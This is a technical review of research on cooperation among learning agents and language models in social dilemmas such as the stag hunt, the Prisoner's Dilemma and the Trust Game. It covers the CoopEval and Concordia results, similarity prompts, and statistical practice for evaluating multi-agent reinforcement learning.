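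In a separate test with a stag hunt, the mechanisms ranked in almost the reverse order. The models averaged 3.67 points out of 5 with no mechanism, 4.96 with simple reputation, 4.79 with repetition and 4.33 with contracts. This may be because a stag hunter uses a record only to predict what its partner will do, while cooperation in the other games also requires players to reward and punish. A mechanism that works in one kind of game therefore might not work in another.

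Under contracts, Claude sometimes agreed to overly generous terms, while Gemini without reasoning averaged more than the payoff for full cooperation, which was possible only at other players' expense. In the Trust Game, Claude wrote contracts that made cooperation stable 83% of the time, but the other five models did so only 50–67% of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues omit a simple alternative for the Trust Game, in which the receiver commits in advance to share. They exclude games where one player commits to an action in advance, on the grounds that defection remains the better choice, which is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, however, the receiver's commitment would let the sender earn 10 by sending and 6 by holding back, and the receiver would end up with 10 instead of 4 (computed).

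All four games also start over each round. GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), instead simulates a society of language-model agents to test whether they can cooperate sustainably. Tewolde and colleagues suggest extending their suite to dilemmas that unfold over time.

### Written scenarios with unfamiliar partners

The 2024 Concordia contest tested language models in written stories across five settings, where an agent had to work out for itself what counted as cooperation. Players described in words what they wanted to do, and a program called the game master decided what happened. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

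| Setting | What the players decide | Skills tagged by the organizers |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | how to play a series of prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken, with time to talk in between | persuasion, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| Pub | which pub to visit with friends who have different favourites, when some pubs may be closed | coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
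| Haggling | what price to accept for fruit | negotiation, calculation |
| Strike | whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike | persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| Two villages | whether to form an alliance against raiders, and how much to contribute | negotiation, persuasion |

Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams could therefore compete only through the code around the model, such as memory, calculations and instructions. This made the contest fair but limited what its results can show about stronger models.

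The contest used the resident and visitor modes of Melting Pot. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organizers then tested them on 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners. The leading agents also played each other, though the paper gives both five and six as the number of finalists. Scores in each scenario ran from 0 for the lowest possible result to 1 for the highest. The organizers ranked the agents by Elo, the rating system from chess, and other ranking methods produced the same top three.

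The average score was 0.426. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9. Only five agents clearly outperformed the organizers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Common failures included losing track of the goal, acting selfishly and departing from the behavior the agent's own code was meant to produce.

Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organizers tagged the scenarios with these skills before the contest, so they could not choose the tags to fit the results. But the tags overlap heavily with the settings. Persuasion applies to every setting except haggling, and coordination applies only to the pub. An agent that does badly in the pub might struggle with coordination or with other features of that setting, such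 as closed pubs and awkward friends. Testing each skill separately would require two versions of the same story that differ only in whether they call for that skill.

### Telling agents how alike they are

Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same choice, which may give them another reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told language models how similar they were to their partner before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

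Suppose a player believes that its partner will copy its choice with probability b and otherwise defect. With the CoopEval payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2b and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 1/2. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which a player treats its own choice as evidence about what its partner will do. It fails under causal decision theory because the player's choice does not cause the partner's.

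The researchers tested nine models with similarity scores from 0% to 100%, asking for each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often (70% of the time) at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. When the prompts did not mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

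Several controls suggest that the models were responding to the word "similarity" as much as to the evidence. Three models often cooperated after reading that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another test, the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, so it gave no information about the partner. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored this score, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Describing the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity made some models cooperate much less.

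Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented scores with real ones. Five models answered questions from four benchmarks. The researchers usually measured similarity by how often the models' answers agreed, but they also had each model read another's answers and reasoning and judge how alike they were. The table shows the resulting cooperation rates, computed from the average payoffs.

| Questions used | Score from comparing answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
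|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard knowledge questions | 2% | 62% |
| Newcomb-like decision problems | 43% | 55% |
| TRAIT, a personality test | 71% | 63% |
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% |

On the hard exam, the models often gave different answers but still judged each other to be similar, so they cooperated. An agent could exploit this by writing explanations that sound familiar.

The paper ranks the best similarity scores based on comparing answers second among all mechanisms, just above mediators. But it compares results from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts reached 84%, mediators 83% and repetition 77%, so similarity, at about 72%, would rank fourth. Even this comparison is approximate because the two studies used different models. With more than two players, similarity did much less to encourage cooperation.

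### Memorized games, changed wording and fixed weights

Language models' training text includes discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, so a benchmark may measure recall of the textbook answer. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that such recall is one reason their models did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their results support this only weakly, since average payoffs under most mechanisms were at least as close to full cooperation in the less familiar Trust Game as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

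They tried to prevent recall by leaving out the names of the games and giving the actions neutral codes, but a model could still recognize the payoffs. A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, lowering T from 3 to 1.5 in their Prisoner's Dilemma produces a stag hunt with p* = 2/3 (computed), in which defecting against a reliable cooperator is a mistake. Kundu and colleagues varied the payoffs and found that the models' choices generally changed as expected, which is better evidence of reasoning than hiding the names provides.

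New scenarios and partners are another safeguard, because a team can't adjust its agent to tests it has never seen. In the Concordia contest, several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones. This suggests that the agents had become too specialized, which would not have been visible with public scenarios alone. New scenarios make a memorized strategy less useful, although a model can still draw on knowledge from its training text.

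Sensitivity to wording is harder to fix, since every prompt has to describe the game somehow. Some models chose differently depending on whether the prompt used the word "similar" or "different", even when the payoffs stayed the same. Researchers should write several descriptions of the same game and report the results for each. If the results vary between descriptions by as much as the effect of a mechanism, the experiment provides little evidence about the mechanism.

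The remaining objection is that these models hardly learn. Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language model in these tests keeps the same weights and can adapt only to what is in its prompt. In CoopEval, the prompt includes at most three past rounds from a series of 15. The Q-learners of Zheng and colleagues needed about 100 rounds before trust began to recover. Longer joint tasks, such as writing software, would give language models more history to use, but the reputation results suggest that more history does not always help them.

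A test with fixed weights is appropriate for someone deploying a model whose weights will not change, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the developer trained the model further on its earnings from these games. Earlier research cited by Tewolde and colleagues found that independent learners tend to learn to defect in single-round dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues' simulation of users switching models partly substitutes for such training, but it can only select among strategies that the six models already have.

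## Running a test and reading its result

Agents in a grid stag hunt may forage rather than hunt because they lack trust, experience of a successful hunt, or the skill to catch a stag. A test of trust has to separate these explanations. The steps, in order, are to state the claim, choose the game, train many independent runs, add control conditions, test the agents with unfamiliar partners, measure what they do as well as what they earn, and report the spread of the results.

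### The claim and the game

The claim "our agents learn to trust each other" is too vague to test. A better claim specifies the agents, the partners and the result that would count against it, such as "when p* is 2/3, at least half of all separately trained pairs will hunt together in 90% or more of their episodes." Researchers should write down the cut-offs before training, because it is easy to find cut-offs afterwards that make the results look good.

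The choice of game depends on the claim being tested. A claim about risk needs a game with a known p* that the researcher can change. If agents hunt equally often at every value of p*, they are probably not responding to the risk.

The examples below use an invented stag hunt. In each episode, two agents that always hunt together earn 50 points each, and two that always forage earn 4 points each.

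### A mean of 27

A run is one complete training from a new random starting point, set by a number called the seed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". Testing one trained pair a thousand times measures that pair's score precisely but doesn't show what another run would learn.

Suppose ten runs of the invented game have a mean score of 27. At least three different results fit (standard deviations computed).

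| What the pairs do | Scores of the ten runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five always hunt and five always forage | five of 50, five of 4 | 24 |
| Every pair hunts in half its episodes and forages in the rest | all near 27 | about 4, with 32 test episodes per run |
| Every pair always hunts but catches about half as many stags as it could | all near 27 | small |

In the first case, the method works completely or not at all. In the second, every pair is inconsistent. In the third, the agents trust each other but hunt badly. The scores are enough to tell the first case from the other two, but telling the second from the third requires a record of behaviour.

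A confidence interval does not help much here. The textbook's formula is the mean plus or minus t × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation, n the number of runs and t a constant (2.26 for ten runs). In the first case, the formula gives an interval from 10 to 44, but no pair scored in that range. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that such an interval describes how well the researcher knows the mean, not how much the agents differ. It recommends plotting individual runs, which would immediately show the two groups.

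The interquartile mean can hide the failures altogether. It drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this makes it less sensitive to unusual seeds. But if 15 of 20 pairs hunt and five forage, the interquartile mean drops all five foraging pairs and gives 50, the same as for a method that never fails (computed). Reporting the share of pairs that hunt avoids both problems.

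### No successes in five runs

If a method finds cooperation with probability q, all n runs fail with probability (1 − q) to the power n. The largest q that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate. The values are computed.

| Runs, all without cooperation | True success rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
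| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |

A method that works almost half the time could therefore still fail five times in a row. By the same reasoning, the three algorithms in *Governing Strategic Dynamics* that reached joint hunting in all 30 runs probably do so at least 90% of the time (computed).

An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of single agents that operate websites, reported that one repair to the agent had worked in 0 of 14 tests and concluded that this kind of training could not produce the repair. When the researchers repeated the same training with five seeds, success rates ranged from 0 to 0.86, and they withdrew the claim. If the 14 tests had been independent, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 19% (computed), but tests that share a training run are not independent.

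Comparing two methods often takes more runs than estimating one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, gives the number of seeds needed when the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. The number rises with the square of the standard deviation, which is a problem for stag hunts, where some runs score 50 and others 4. Showing that a method raises the share of pairs that hunt from 50% to 70% takes about 90 runs of each method (computed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference).

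Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs. If all five runs of one method produce cooperation and none of the other method's five do, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If four runs of one method and one of the other produce cooperation, the probability is about 21% (both figures computed).

Published advice on the number of runs differs widely. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the average confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and the researchers saw little benefit in using more than five on most tasks. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. *CRAX* measures how narrow the interval is, while *Position* checks whether it contains the true value as often as it should.

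A bootstrap interval, which is built by repeatedly resampling the scores a researcher already has, can mislead when a stag hunt is run only a few times. Suppose a method achieves joint hunting, which scores 50, in 70% of runs. In a test of five runs, all five will succeed about one time in six. Resampling five scores of 50 always gives 50, so the interval has zero width, even though the true mean is 36 (computed). *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) also warns that the usual tests misstate the chance of error when the data break their assumptions.

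Ten runs are reasonable for a first look at a small grid game, but a claim that agents *cannot* learn to cooperate needs at least 40.

### Control conditions

Each control removes one possible obstacle and leaves as much of the game as possible unchanged.

| Control | What it removes | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| One controller chooses every agent's action | the need to predict or trust anyone | if it fails too, the cause is not distrust |
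| Common reward | conflicting interests | if cooperation appears, the separate rewards were an obstacle |
| A scripted partner that always cooperates | doubt about the partner | in a stag hunt, an agent that still forages lacks the skill or has not discovered the reward |
| A scripted partner that never cooperates | any gain from cooperating | an agent that keeps cooperating is not responding to its partner |

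**One controller.** A single policy sees what all the agents see, moves all of them and receives their total reward. If it never learns to hunt, the stag may be too hard to catch or find. If it does learn, that is weaker evidence that separate agents could catch and find the stag, because the controller has more information than any of them. A single controller also becomes impractical in large groups. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and seven have 78,125 (computed).

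Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) ran something close to this control in an apple-harvesting game, described in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples, while groups on a larger map went through a long period of exhausting them. An agent using this learning method could therefore learn restraint, though the comparison is inexact because the maps differed.

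A **common reward** removes the conflict between agents but not necessarily the risk. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's table with a penalty of −3, p* is still 2/5 when both agents receive the average reward, so if each agent strongly doubts that the other will hunt, both can end up foraging. Agents may also fail under this control because it is hard to learn which actions helped, as Guo and colleagues suggest for Clean Up.

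Researchers can train a new agent beside a scripted partner that always hunts to see whether the agent can learn its half of the task. They can also pair an already trained agent with the same partner to see whether the agent adapts. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rewards favour defecting against a constant cooperator, so defection does not indicate a lack of skill.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, aimed for agents that are nice (they begin by cooperating), provokable (they try to avoid exploitation) and forgiving (they try to return to cooperation). The two constant partners cannot test forgiveness, so the test also needs a third scripted partner that defects for a while and then cooperates again.

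Tests of language models need one more control, because the models may coordinate by choosing the same label. Two models told to pick one of ten numbered levers may both pick lever 1. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) prevents this by giving each player its own random numbering of the levers, which stays fixed throughout the game.

### Building a cross-play table

To build the table, the researcher pairs the first player from one run with the second player from another, has them play enough episodes for a stable average score, and repeats this for every combination. Each row corresponds to the run that supplied the first player, and each column to the run that supplied the second. The diagonal holds the self-play scores.

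This invented example shows four runs of the stag hunt on a map with a northern and a southern stag. Each entry is the average reward of the two players.

| | Second player from A | from B | from C | from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player from A | **50** | 48 | 0 | 2 |
| First player from B | 46 | **50** | 0 | 2 |
| First player from C | 0 | 0 | **50** | 2 |
| First player from D | 2 | 2 | 2 | **4** |

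The mean score is 38.5 in self-play but 8.8 in cross-play, so the agents do much worse with strangers. The individual entries suggest why. Agents from A and B work well together, so they probably both go to the same stag. Agents from C hunt perfectly with each other but earn nothing with A or B, so they probably wait at the other stag. Agents from D forage. A and C fail together because their conventions differ, whereas D's problem may be a lack of trust. Recordings would confirm this.

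No pair in the table scores close to the cross-play mean. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn at random to swerve left or right, and so crash half the time with robots from other runs. That rate averages pairs that always crash with pairs that never do. An average can even make a convention look as if it has no effect. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two equally good conventions earn 2 when they match and −2 when they clash. The cross-play average in a large population is 0, although a safe action would earn every pair 1.

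The twelve off-diagonal entries are not independent measurements, because D is only one of the four runs but appears in half of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore calculate the margin of error from pairings in which each run appears only once, so ten runs give five pairings instead of 90. The full table is still the best way to see which conventions exist.

Wolski and colleagues discard agents with low self-play scores, but that rule would remove D and, with it, the evidence of distrust. A better filter would test skill, for example by checking whether an agent can catch a stag with a partner that always hunts.

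A low cross-play score can also come from a training setting. Many algorithms give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps them exploring. Forkel and colleagues found that the size of this bonus strongly affected cross-play in Hanabi and Overcooked. With a large enough bonus, ordinary agents in Hanabi coordinated almost as well with strangers as with their training partners. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make every run learn the same policy also made that policy perform very poorly. Researchers should try a wide range of bonus sizes before concluding that a method produces incompatible agents.

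Of all unfamiliar partners, agents from other runs of the same method differ least from the agent being tested. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) describes them as too similar for a rigorous test and adds 40 partners from four other training methods. Using different implementations of one method made no difference in Yokai, but a test meant to support a claim about strangers in general should include agents from other methods and, as in Melting Pot, partners that the developers never trained with.

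### Measuring behaviour as well as reward

Two teams can earn the same reward with very different amounts of teamwork. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) counts how often one chef in Overcooked does something that the other then uses, such as leaving an onion on the counter for the other to cook. The count excludes objects that the chefs only pass back and forth or that never contribute to a delivered soup. In Counter Circuit, where one chef can do everything, two kinds of agent each earned 120 points when paired with copies of themselves, but one kind averaged 10.2 useful handovers and the other 1.8.

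The researchers then added a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter. Two of the four kinds of agent ignored every onion and earned nothing, and the other two ignored 76% and 89% of them. Reward is a fair measure of teamwork only where the task requires teamwork. In games with people, reward correlated strongly with useful handovers in Forced Coordination (0.81), where neither chef can finish a soup alone, but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19).

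Measures of restraint can also mislead, because an agent may leave apples uneaten either to save them or because it is bad at finding them. In the game by Perolat and colleagues, apples stayed plentiful at the start of training, when the agents moved at random. As the agents got better at harvesting, they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start. Scoring restraint by the number of apples left would therefore have placed the untrained agents among the most restrained.

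A resource may also survive just because it is plentiful. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) points out that in some versions of its fishing game, every agent can harvest at full effort without exhausting the stock. A simple way to check whether an agent is unable to harvest well is to put it in an orchard where apples always grow back quickly. An agent that was holding back on purpose should now eat much more, while an incapable one will still leave apples behind.

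A good behavioural measure counts choices for which the agent had a real alternative. In an orchard, it would be the number of times an agent walked away from the last apple in a patch, divided by the number of times it could have taken that apple. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) reports a similar measure for the GovSim simulation, the percentage of actions that take more than the resource can sustain. In a stag hunt, the measure should separate unwillingness from bad timing by recording how often an agent approaches the stag, how long it waits there alone, and how often the pair succeeds.

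A measure of cooperation should also count how many agents took part. SocialJax measures cooperation in Coop Mining by the gold mined, which would rank selfish agents (298) as more cooperative than agents that shared part of their reward (204). Yet the agents that shared earned far more. Either more miners joined in for each piece of gold, or the two sets of figures describe different agents.

Leibo and colleagues treat cooperativeness as a property of whole policies, not single actions. Firing a beam may be aggression in one episode and punishment of a thief in another, so a count of beam firings has to include what happened before each one. Biswas and colleagues found that rewarding agents for useful handovers increased the number of handovers without reducing the score. This is a promising training method, but the handover count can no longer be an independent test of agents trained this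 way.

### Published standards and how often papers meet them

The most detailed standard for cooperative games comes from Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. Its defaults are:

- ten independent training runs for each method and task;
- 32 test episodes after every 10,000 steps of training, and 320 for the final score;
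- means with 95% confidence intervals for each task, and interquartile means across tasks;
- all settings, code and raw results made public.

The protocol bases the final score on the best joint policy found at any point in training. That suits a team that will deploy its best agents, but it is risky in a social dilemma. In the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, a researcher who stopped training during the depletion period and chose the best policy so far would select agents that had hardly learned anything. Studies of whether cooperation lasts should report the final policies and the whole training curve.

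Gorsane and colleagues also examined 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many did not report how often or how many times they tested their agents. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little improvement. The share of papers reporting their test runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. Neither audit covers papers published after 2022, so current practice may differ.

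Conferences have since made some reporting compulsory. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without a completed checklist, which *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) reproduces. One question is whether the paper reports error bars or other information on statistical significance. Authors may answer no, and the question sets no minimum number of runs. *MAGIC* (2026), a multi-agent paper, answers yes based on five seeds, half the number that Gorsane and colleagues recommend.

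Scoring rules are another source of error in tests of language-model agents. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports an audit of 50 popular code repositories that found 37 discrepancies in reporting rules, such as how to count a run that crashed. Scoring the same records under different rules could reverse the ranking of models. The paper proposes that researchers publish the full record of each run, the scoring rule and a list of everything they left out. Researchers could still choose a flattering measure, but others could recalculate the result.

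### Signs that a result should not be believed

- **The authors chose the tasks without explaining how.** Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an early StarCraft comparison in which QMIX beat a simpler method on 14 maps. On a plausible selection of six of those maps, the difference disappeared.
- **The rival method does worse than in other papers.** Published scores for QMIX on the same map differ even when the game version and training time match. An improvement over a badly tuned rival may disappear once both methods receive equal effort.
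- **The paper gives the number of test episodes but not of training runs.** Thousands of episodes may all come from one lucky pair.
- **The gain is smaller than the usual difference between two runs of the same method**, and there are only a few runs of each.
- **The paper credits agents with restraint but shows no untrained agents.** Random movement also leaves apples on the trees.
- **The explanation is distrust, but no control shows that the agents could have cooperated.** The agents that never caught a fleeing stag in Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments would have looked just as distrustful.

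## What happens when the same game is made more complex

A researcher can make a game harder to learn without changing its rewards, for example by making the stag's movements unpredictable. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* tests whether this changes which equilibrium agents reach. Yasir, Howes and colleagues kept the rewards of one stag hunt constant and varied three features of the grid. In some versions, the agents learned only to forage. The researchers conclude that complexity drives agents to the risk-dominant equilibrium, but the payoffs and control runs suggest that the agents mostly failed to discover joint hunting.

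### Eight versions of one stag hunt

The game adapts Nesterov-Rappoport's program for Markov Stag Hunt and places two agents, one stag and two plants on a 5 × 5 grid. Both agents can see where everything is. They receive 25 points each if they step on the stag together. An agent that reaches a plant receives 2 points, and one that meets the stag alone loses 1. An agent freezes after its first reward or penalty, and the episode ends once both have frozen. Each agent therefore gets one result per episode, as in a single round of a game defined by a payoff table.

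Each letter in a variant's name shows whether a feature is fixed (F) or random (R). With a fixed start, the agents begin in the top two corners and the stag in the centre. Movement counts as fixed when the stag always walks toward the nearest agent.

| Variant | Agents' start | Stag's start | Stag's movement | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFF | fixed | fixed | toward nearest agent | partial hunting |
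| RFF | random | fixed | toward nearest agent | partial hunting |
| FRF | fixed | random | toward nearest agent | partial hunting |
| RRF | random | random | toward nearest agent | partial hunting |
| FRR | fixed | random | random | partial hunting |
| FFR | fixed | fixed | random | foraging |
| RFR | random | fixed | random | foraging |
| RRR | random | random | random | foraging |

The agents were independent learners trained with PPO, with five runs per variant. Each run lasted 1,000 iterations, or 4 million steps (computed). A pair that always hunts together earns 50 points per episode, and a pair that always forages earns 4. In the last three variants, the average score rarely rose above 4. In the other five, it was higher but did not settle at 50. The paper calls this a mixed strategy, but an average over five runs could also come from some pairs that hunt and others that forage.

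Yasir and colleagues then tested whether agents could learn to hunt in the three foraging variants, using a two-stage training curriculum. For the first 500 iterations, plants were worth nothing and agents lost 0.5 points per step. For the next 500, the original rewards applied. Average rewards in the second stage were well above what agents can earn by foraging alone, so joint hunting was possible in all three variants.

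According to the paper, the first stage leaves only the cooperative equilibrium. But joint foraging is still an equilibrium in the payoff table, because an agent that hunts alone loses 1 point and a forager loses nothing. Removing the reward for plants lowers the calculated value of p* from 0.12 to 0.04, not accounting for lost time.

### What the payoffs predict

The curriculum produced hunters that could be compared with the foragers from ordinary training. The researchers filled in a payoff table for each of the three variants using the method of Leibo and colleagues, averaging over 5,000 episodes. The table below gives the first player's payoffs. The last two rows are computed.

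| | FFR | RFR | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter with a hunter | 15.29 | 10.76 | 8.38 |
| Hunter with a forager | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Forager with a hunter | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Forager with a forager | 1.98 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| Critical belief, p* | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Episodes in which two hunters catch the stag | 58–63% | 38–45% | 28–36% |

The second player's payoffs give critical beliefs of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.19, and the stated rewards of 25, 2 and −1 give 0.12. All are far below 1/2, so joint hunting is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The paper calls foraging risk-dominant because it avoids the danger of hunting alone, but foraging does so in every stag hunt, whatever the payoffs.

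If two players start with evenly spread beliefs and p* is 0.19, both start above p* in about 66% of cases and below it in about 4% (computed). The payoffs alone therefore suggest a good deal of hunting even in RRR.

The measured tables do support the paper's claim that joint foraging is an equilibrium. A hunter paired with a forager earns about 0.4 points, while a second forager would earn about 1.9, so neither forager gains by switching alone. The tables also show that complexity made hunting somewhat less attractive. Trained hunters caught a randomly moving stag in only some episodes, and their success fell as more features became random. As a result, p* nearly doubled from FFR to RRR, but it remained low.

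### Failing to trust and failing to discover

An agent fails to trust when it could hunt but expects its partner not to. It fails to discover hunting when it has made too few joint catches to learn that they are rewarding. Both kinds of agent forage, and if they are reinforcement learners, both estimate a low reward for approaching the stag. But an agent that has not discovered hunting may forage even when there is no partner to distrust.

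In a payoff table, an untrained partner hunts about half the time, so hunting would return 12 points on average with these rewards (computed). On the grid, as in the original Markov Stag Hunt, when both agents move at random, one that lands on the stag finds its partner there only one time in 25. Reaching the stag is then worth 0.04 points on average, compared with 2 for a plant (computed). The chance of meeting there would have to be about 12% for hunting to be worthwhile. Agents are therefore likely to learn to forage first, and once they go straight to the plants, they rarely meet at the stag.

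The stag's movement affects how quickly the agents can escape this pattern. If the stag moves toward agents, two agents waiting together next to it will catch it on the next step. If it moves at random in the middle of the grid, it steps onto their square only about one time in four (computed). A stag that approaches agents also mauls lone agents, but with these rewards one joint catch makes up for 25 maulings.

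The single-controller runs are the best evidence that distrust doesn't explain the failures. In these runs, Yasir and colleagues trained one policy to move both agents. It failed in the same three variants, although it had no partner to predict. Its results also varied widely between runs in the other five variants, including FFF, where nothing is random. Yasir and colleagues attribute this variation to early biases in training, an explanation that fits a failure to discover hunting.

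The results for FRR and FFR are also hard to reconcile with the paper's account. FRR has two random features and FFR only one, yet agents hunted in FRR and foraged in FFR. This may be because FRR sometimes places the stag in the top row between the agents, two steps from each, and these easy starts could teach them to hunt. That explanation is incomplete, because RRR has easy starts too, though in many different positions. With five runs per variant, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

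The number of random features therefore does not predict the result. Agents hunted in all four variants where the stag approached them, but in only one of the four where it moved at random. A stag that approaches agents is both more predictable and easier to meet, and this comparison does not separate the two effects. Testing a stag that stands still, or follows a fixed route regardless of where the agents are, would separate them.

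In his thesis, Nesterov-Rappoport used the original program to train two pairs of agents, with plants worth 1 point and a joint catch worth 5. The penalty for meeting the stag alone was 0.5 for one pair and 1 for the other. The larger penalty raises p* from 0.27 to 0.33 (computed), so distrust should be greater. Yet the pair with the larger penalty began to seek out the stag halfway through training, and the other pair never did. These are single runs, so the difference may be luck, but such a late change looks more like a discovery than a gradual growth of confidence.

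### What longer training can settle

Yasir and colleagues tested whether brief training or poor settings explained the agents' foraging. For each foraging variant, they ran an automatic search over seven settings, including the learning rate and the bonus for unpredictable actions, which was zero in the main runs. They then trained new agents with the best settings for 12,000 iterations, 12 times as long as before, but the agents still foraged.

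This makes it unlikely that a little more training time would have been enough. The agents may still have failed to discover how to hunt the stag together, because agents that go straight to the plants get little new experience of the stag however long they train. The search was also small, with five trials per variant to cover seven settings. Raising the bonus for unpredictable actions makes each agent move more randomly, but it does not get both agents to the same square at the same time.

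The curriculum shows that agents can hunt and that they keep hunting after the original rewards return. It is weaker evidence about why they foraged before. Agents that learn to hunt in the first stage start the second with a partner that often hunts, so they would probably keep hunting even if p* were much higher.

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) showed this earlier in a similar grid, with 5 points each for a joint catch, 2 for an apple and a loss of 2 for meeting the monster alone. Here p* is 0.57 (computed), so foraging really is risk-dominant. Standard policy gradient failed to find joint hunting. The researchers then trained separate pairs under several randomly chosen sets of rewards, tested them in the original game and continued training the best pair there. The final agents met and then walked toward the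 monster together. The same approach worked with three agents. Each result comes from three training runs.

Giving both agents the sum of their rewards was not enough, although it lowers p* to 0.29 (computed). Risk alone does not easily explain this failure. Agents on random squares would lose 1.72 points on average by stepping on the monster (computed), so they learn early to avoid it. Encouraging exploration in general did not work either. In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022), agents in the same game still settled for the apples, whether training used repeated restarts or a bonus for unfamiliar situations.

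In a payoff table, by contrast, discovery is easy, so the payoffs are the main obstacle. Tang and colleagues prove that when p* is above 1/2 and the starting probabilities of hunting are evenly spread, policy gradient finds joint hunting with probability at most 1 − p*² (restated here in terms of p*). Suppose joint hunting pays 4, foraging beside a hunter pays 3 and joint foraging pays 1. The limit is then 27% if the penalty for hunting alone is 5, and 2% if it is 100 (both calculated here). In ten runs for each penalty, agents rarely learned to hunt, and even less often as the penalty grew. The proof does not apply to the game of Yasir and colleagues, where p* is far below 1/2.

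### Larger penalties and larger maps

Other experiments vary one feature of a game at a time. In those that make joint success harder to reach by chance, the results mostly fit the discovery explanation, even when the agents share one reward.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a game with eight predators, in which at least two must act together to capture a prey. The researchers varied the penalty for a lone attempt from 0 to 5. All the methods did well without a penalty. As the penalty grew, the existing methods learned to avoid capturing and earned rewards of about zero, while the researchers' own method still succeeded with a penalty of 5.

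*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar game, in which a joint capture earns the team 10 points. VDN, a simple value decomposition method, learned to capture when the penalty for attempting alone was 2 but failed when it was 4. For two predators beside a prey, an attempt has a positive expected reward if the partner is at least 17% likely to join with a penalty of 2, or 29% with a penalty of 4 (calculated for this report, ignoring later steps). The agents have no conflict of interest, but each still has to expect its partner to act at the right moment. A larger penalty therefore makes it harder both to discover joint capture and to rely on a partner.

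Requiring more agents for a task has a similar effect. In one task in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), five vehicles must observe a single point together. Vehicles rewarded for their individual exploration crowded into the same areas and never succeeded. Those rewarded for their contribution to the group's exploration spread out and found the solution.

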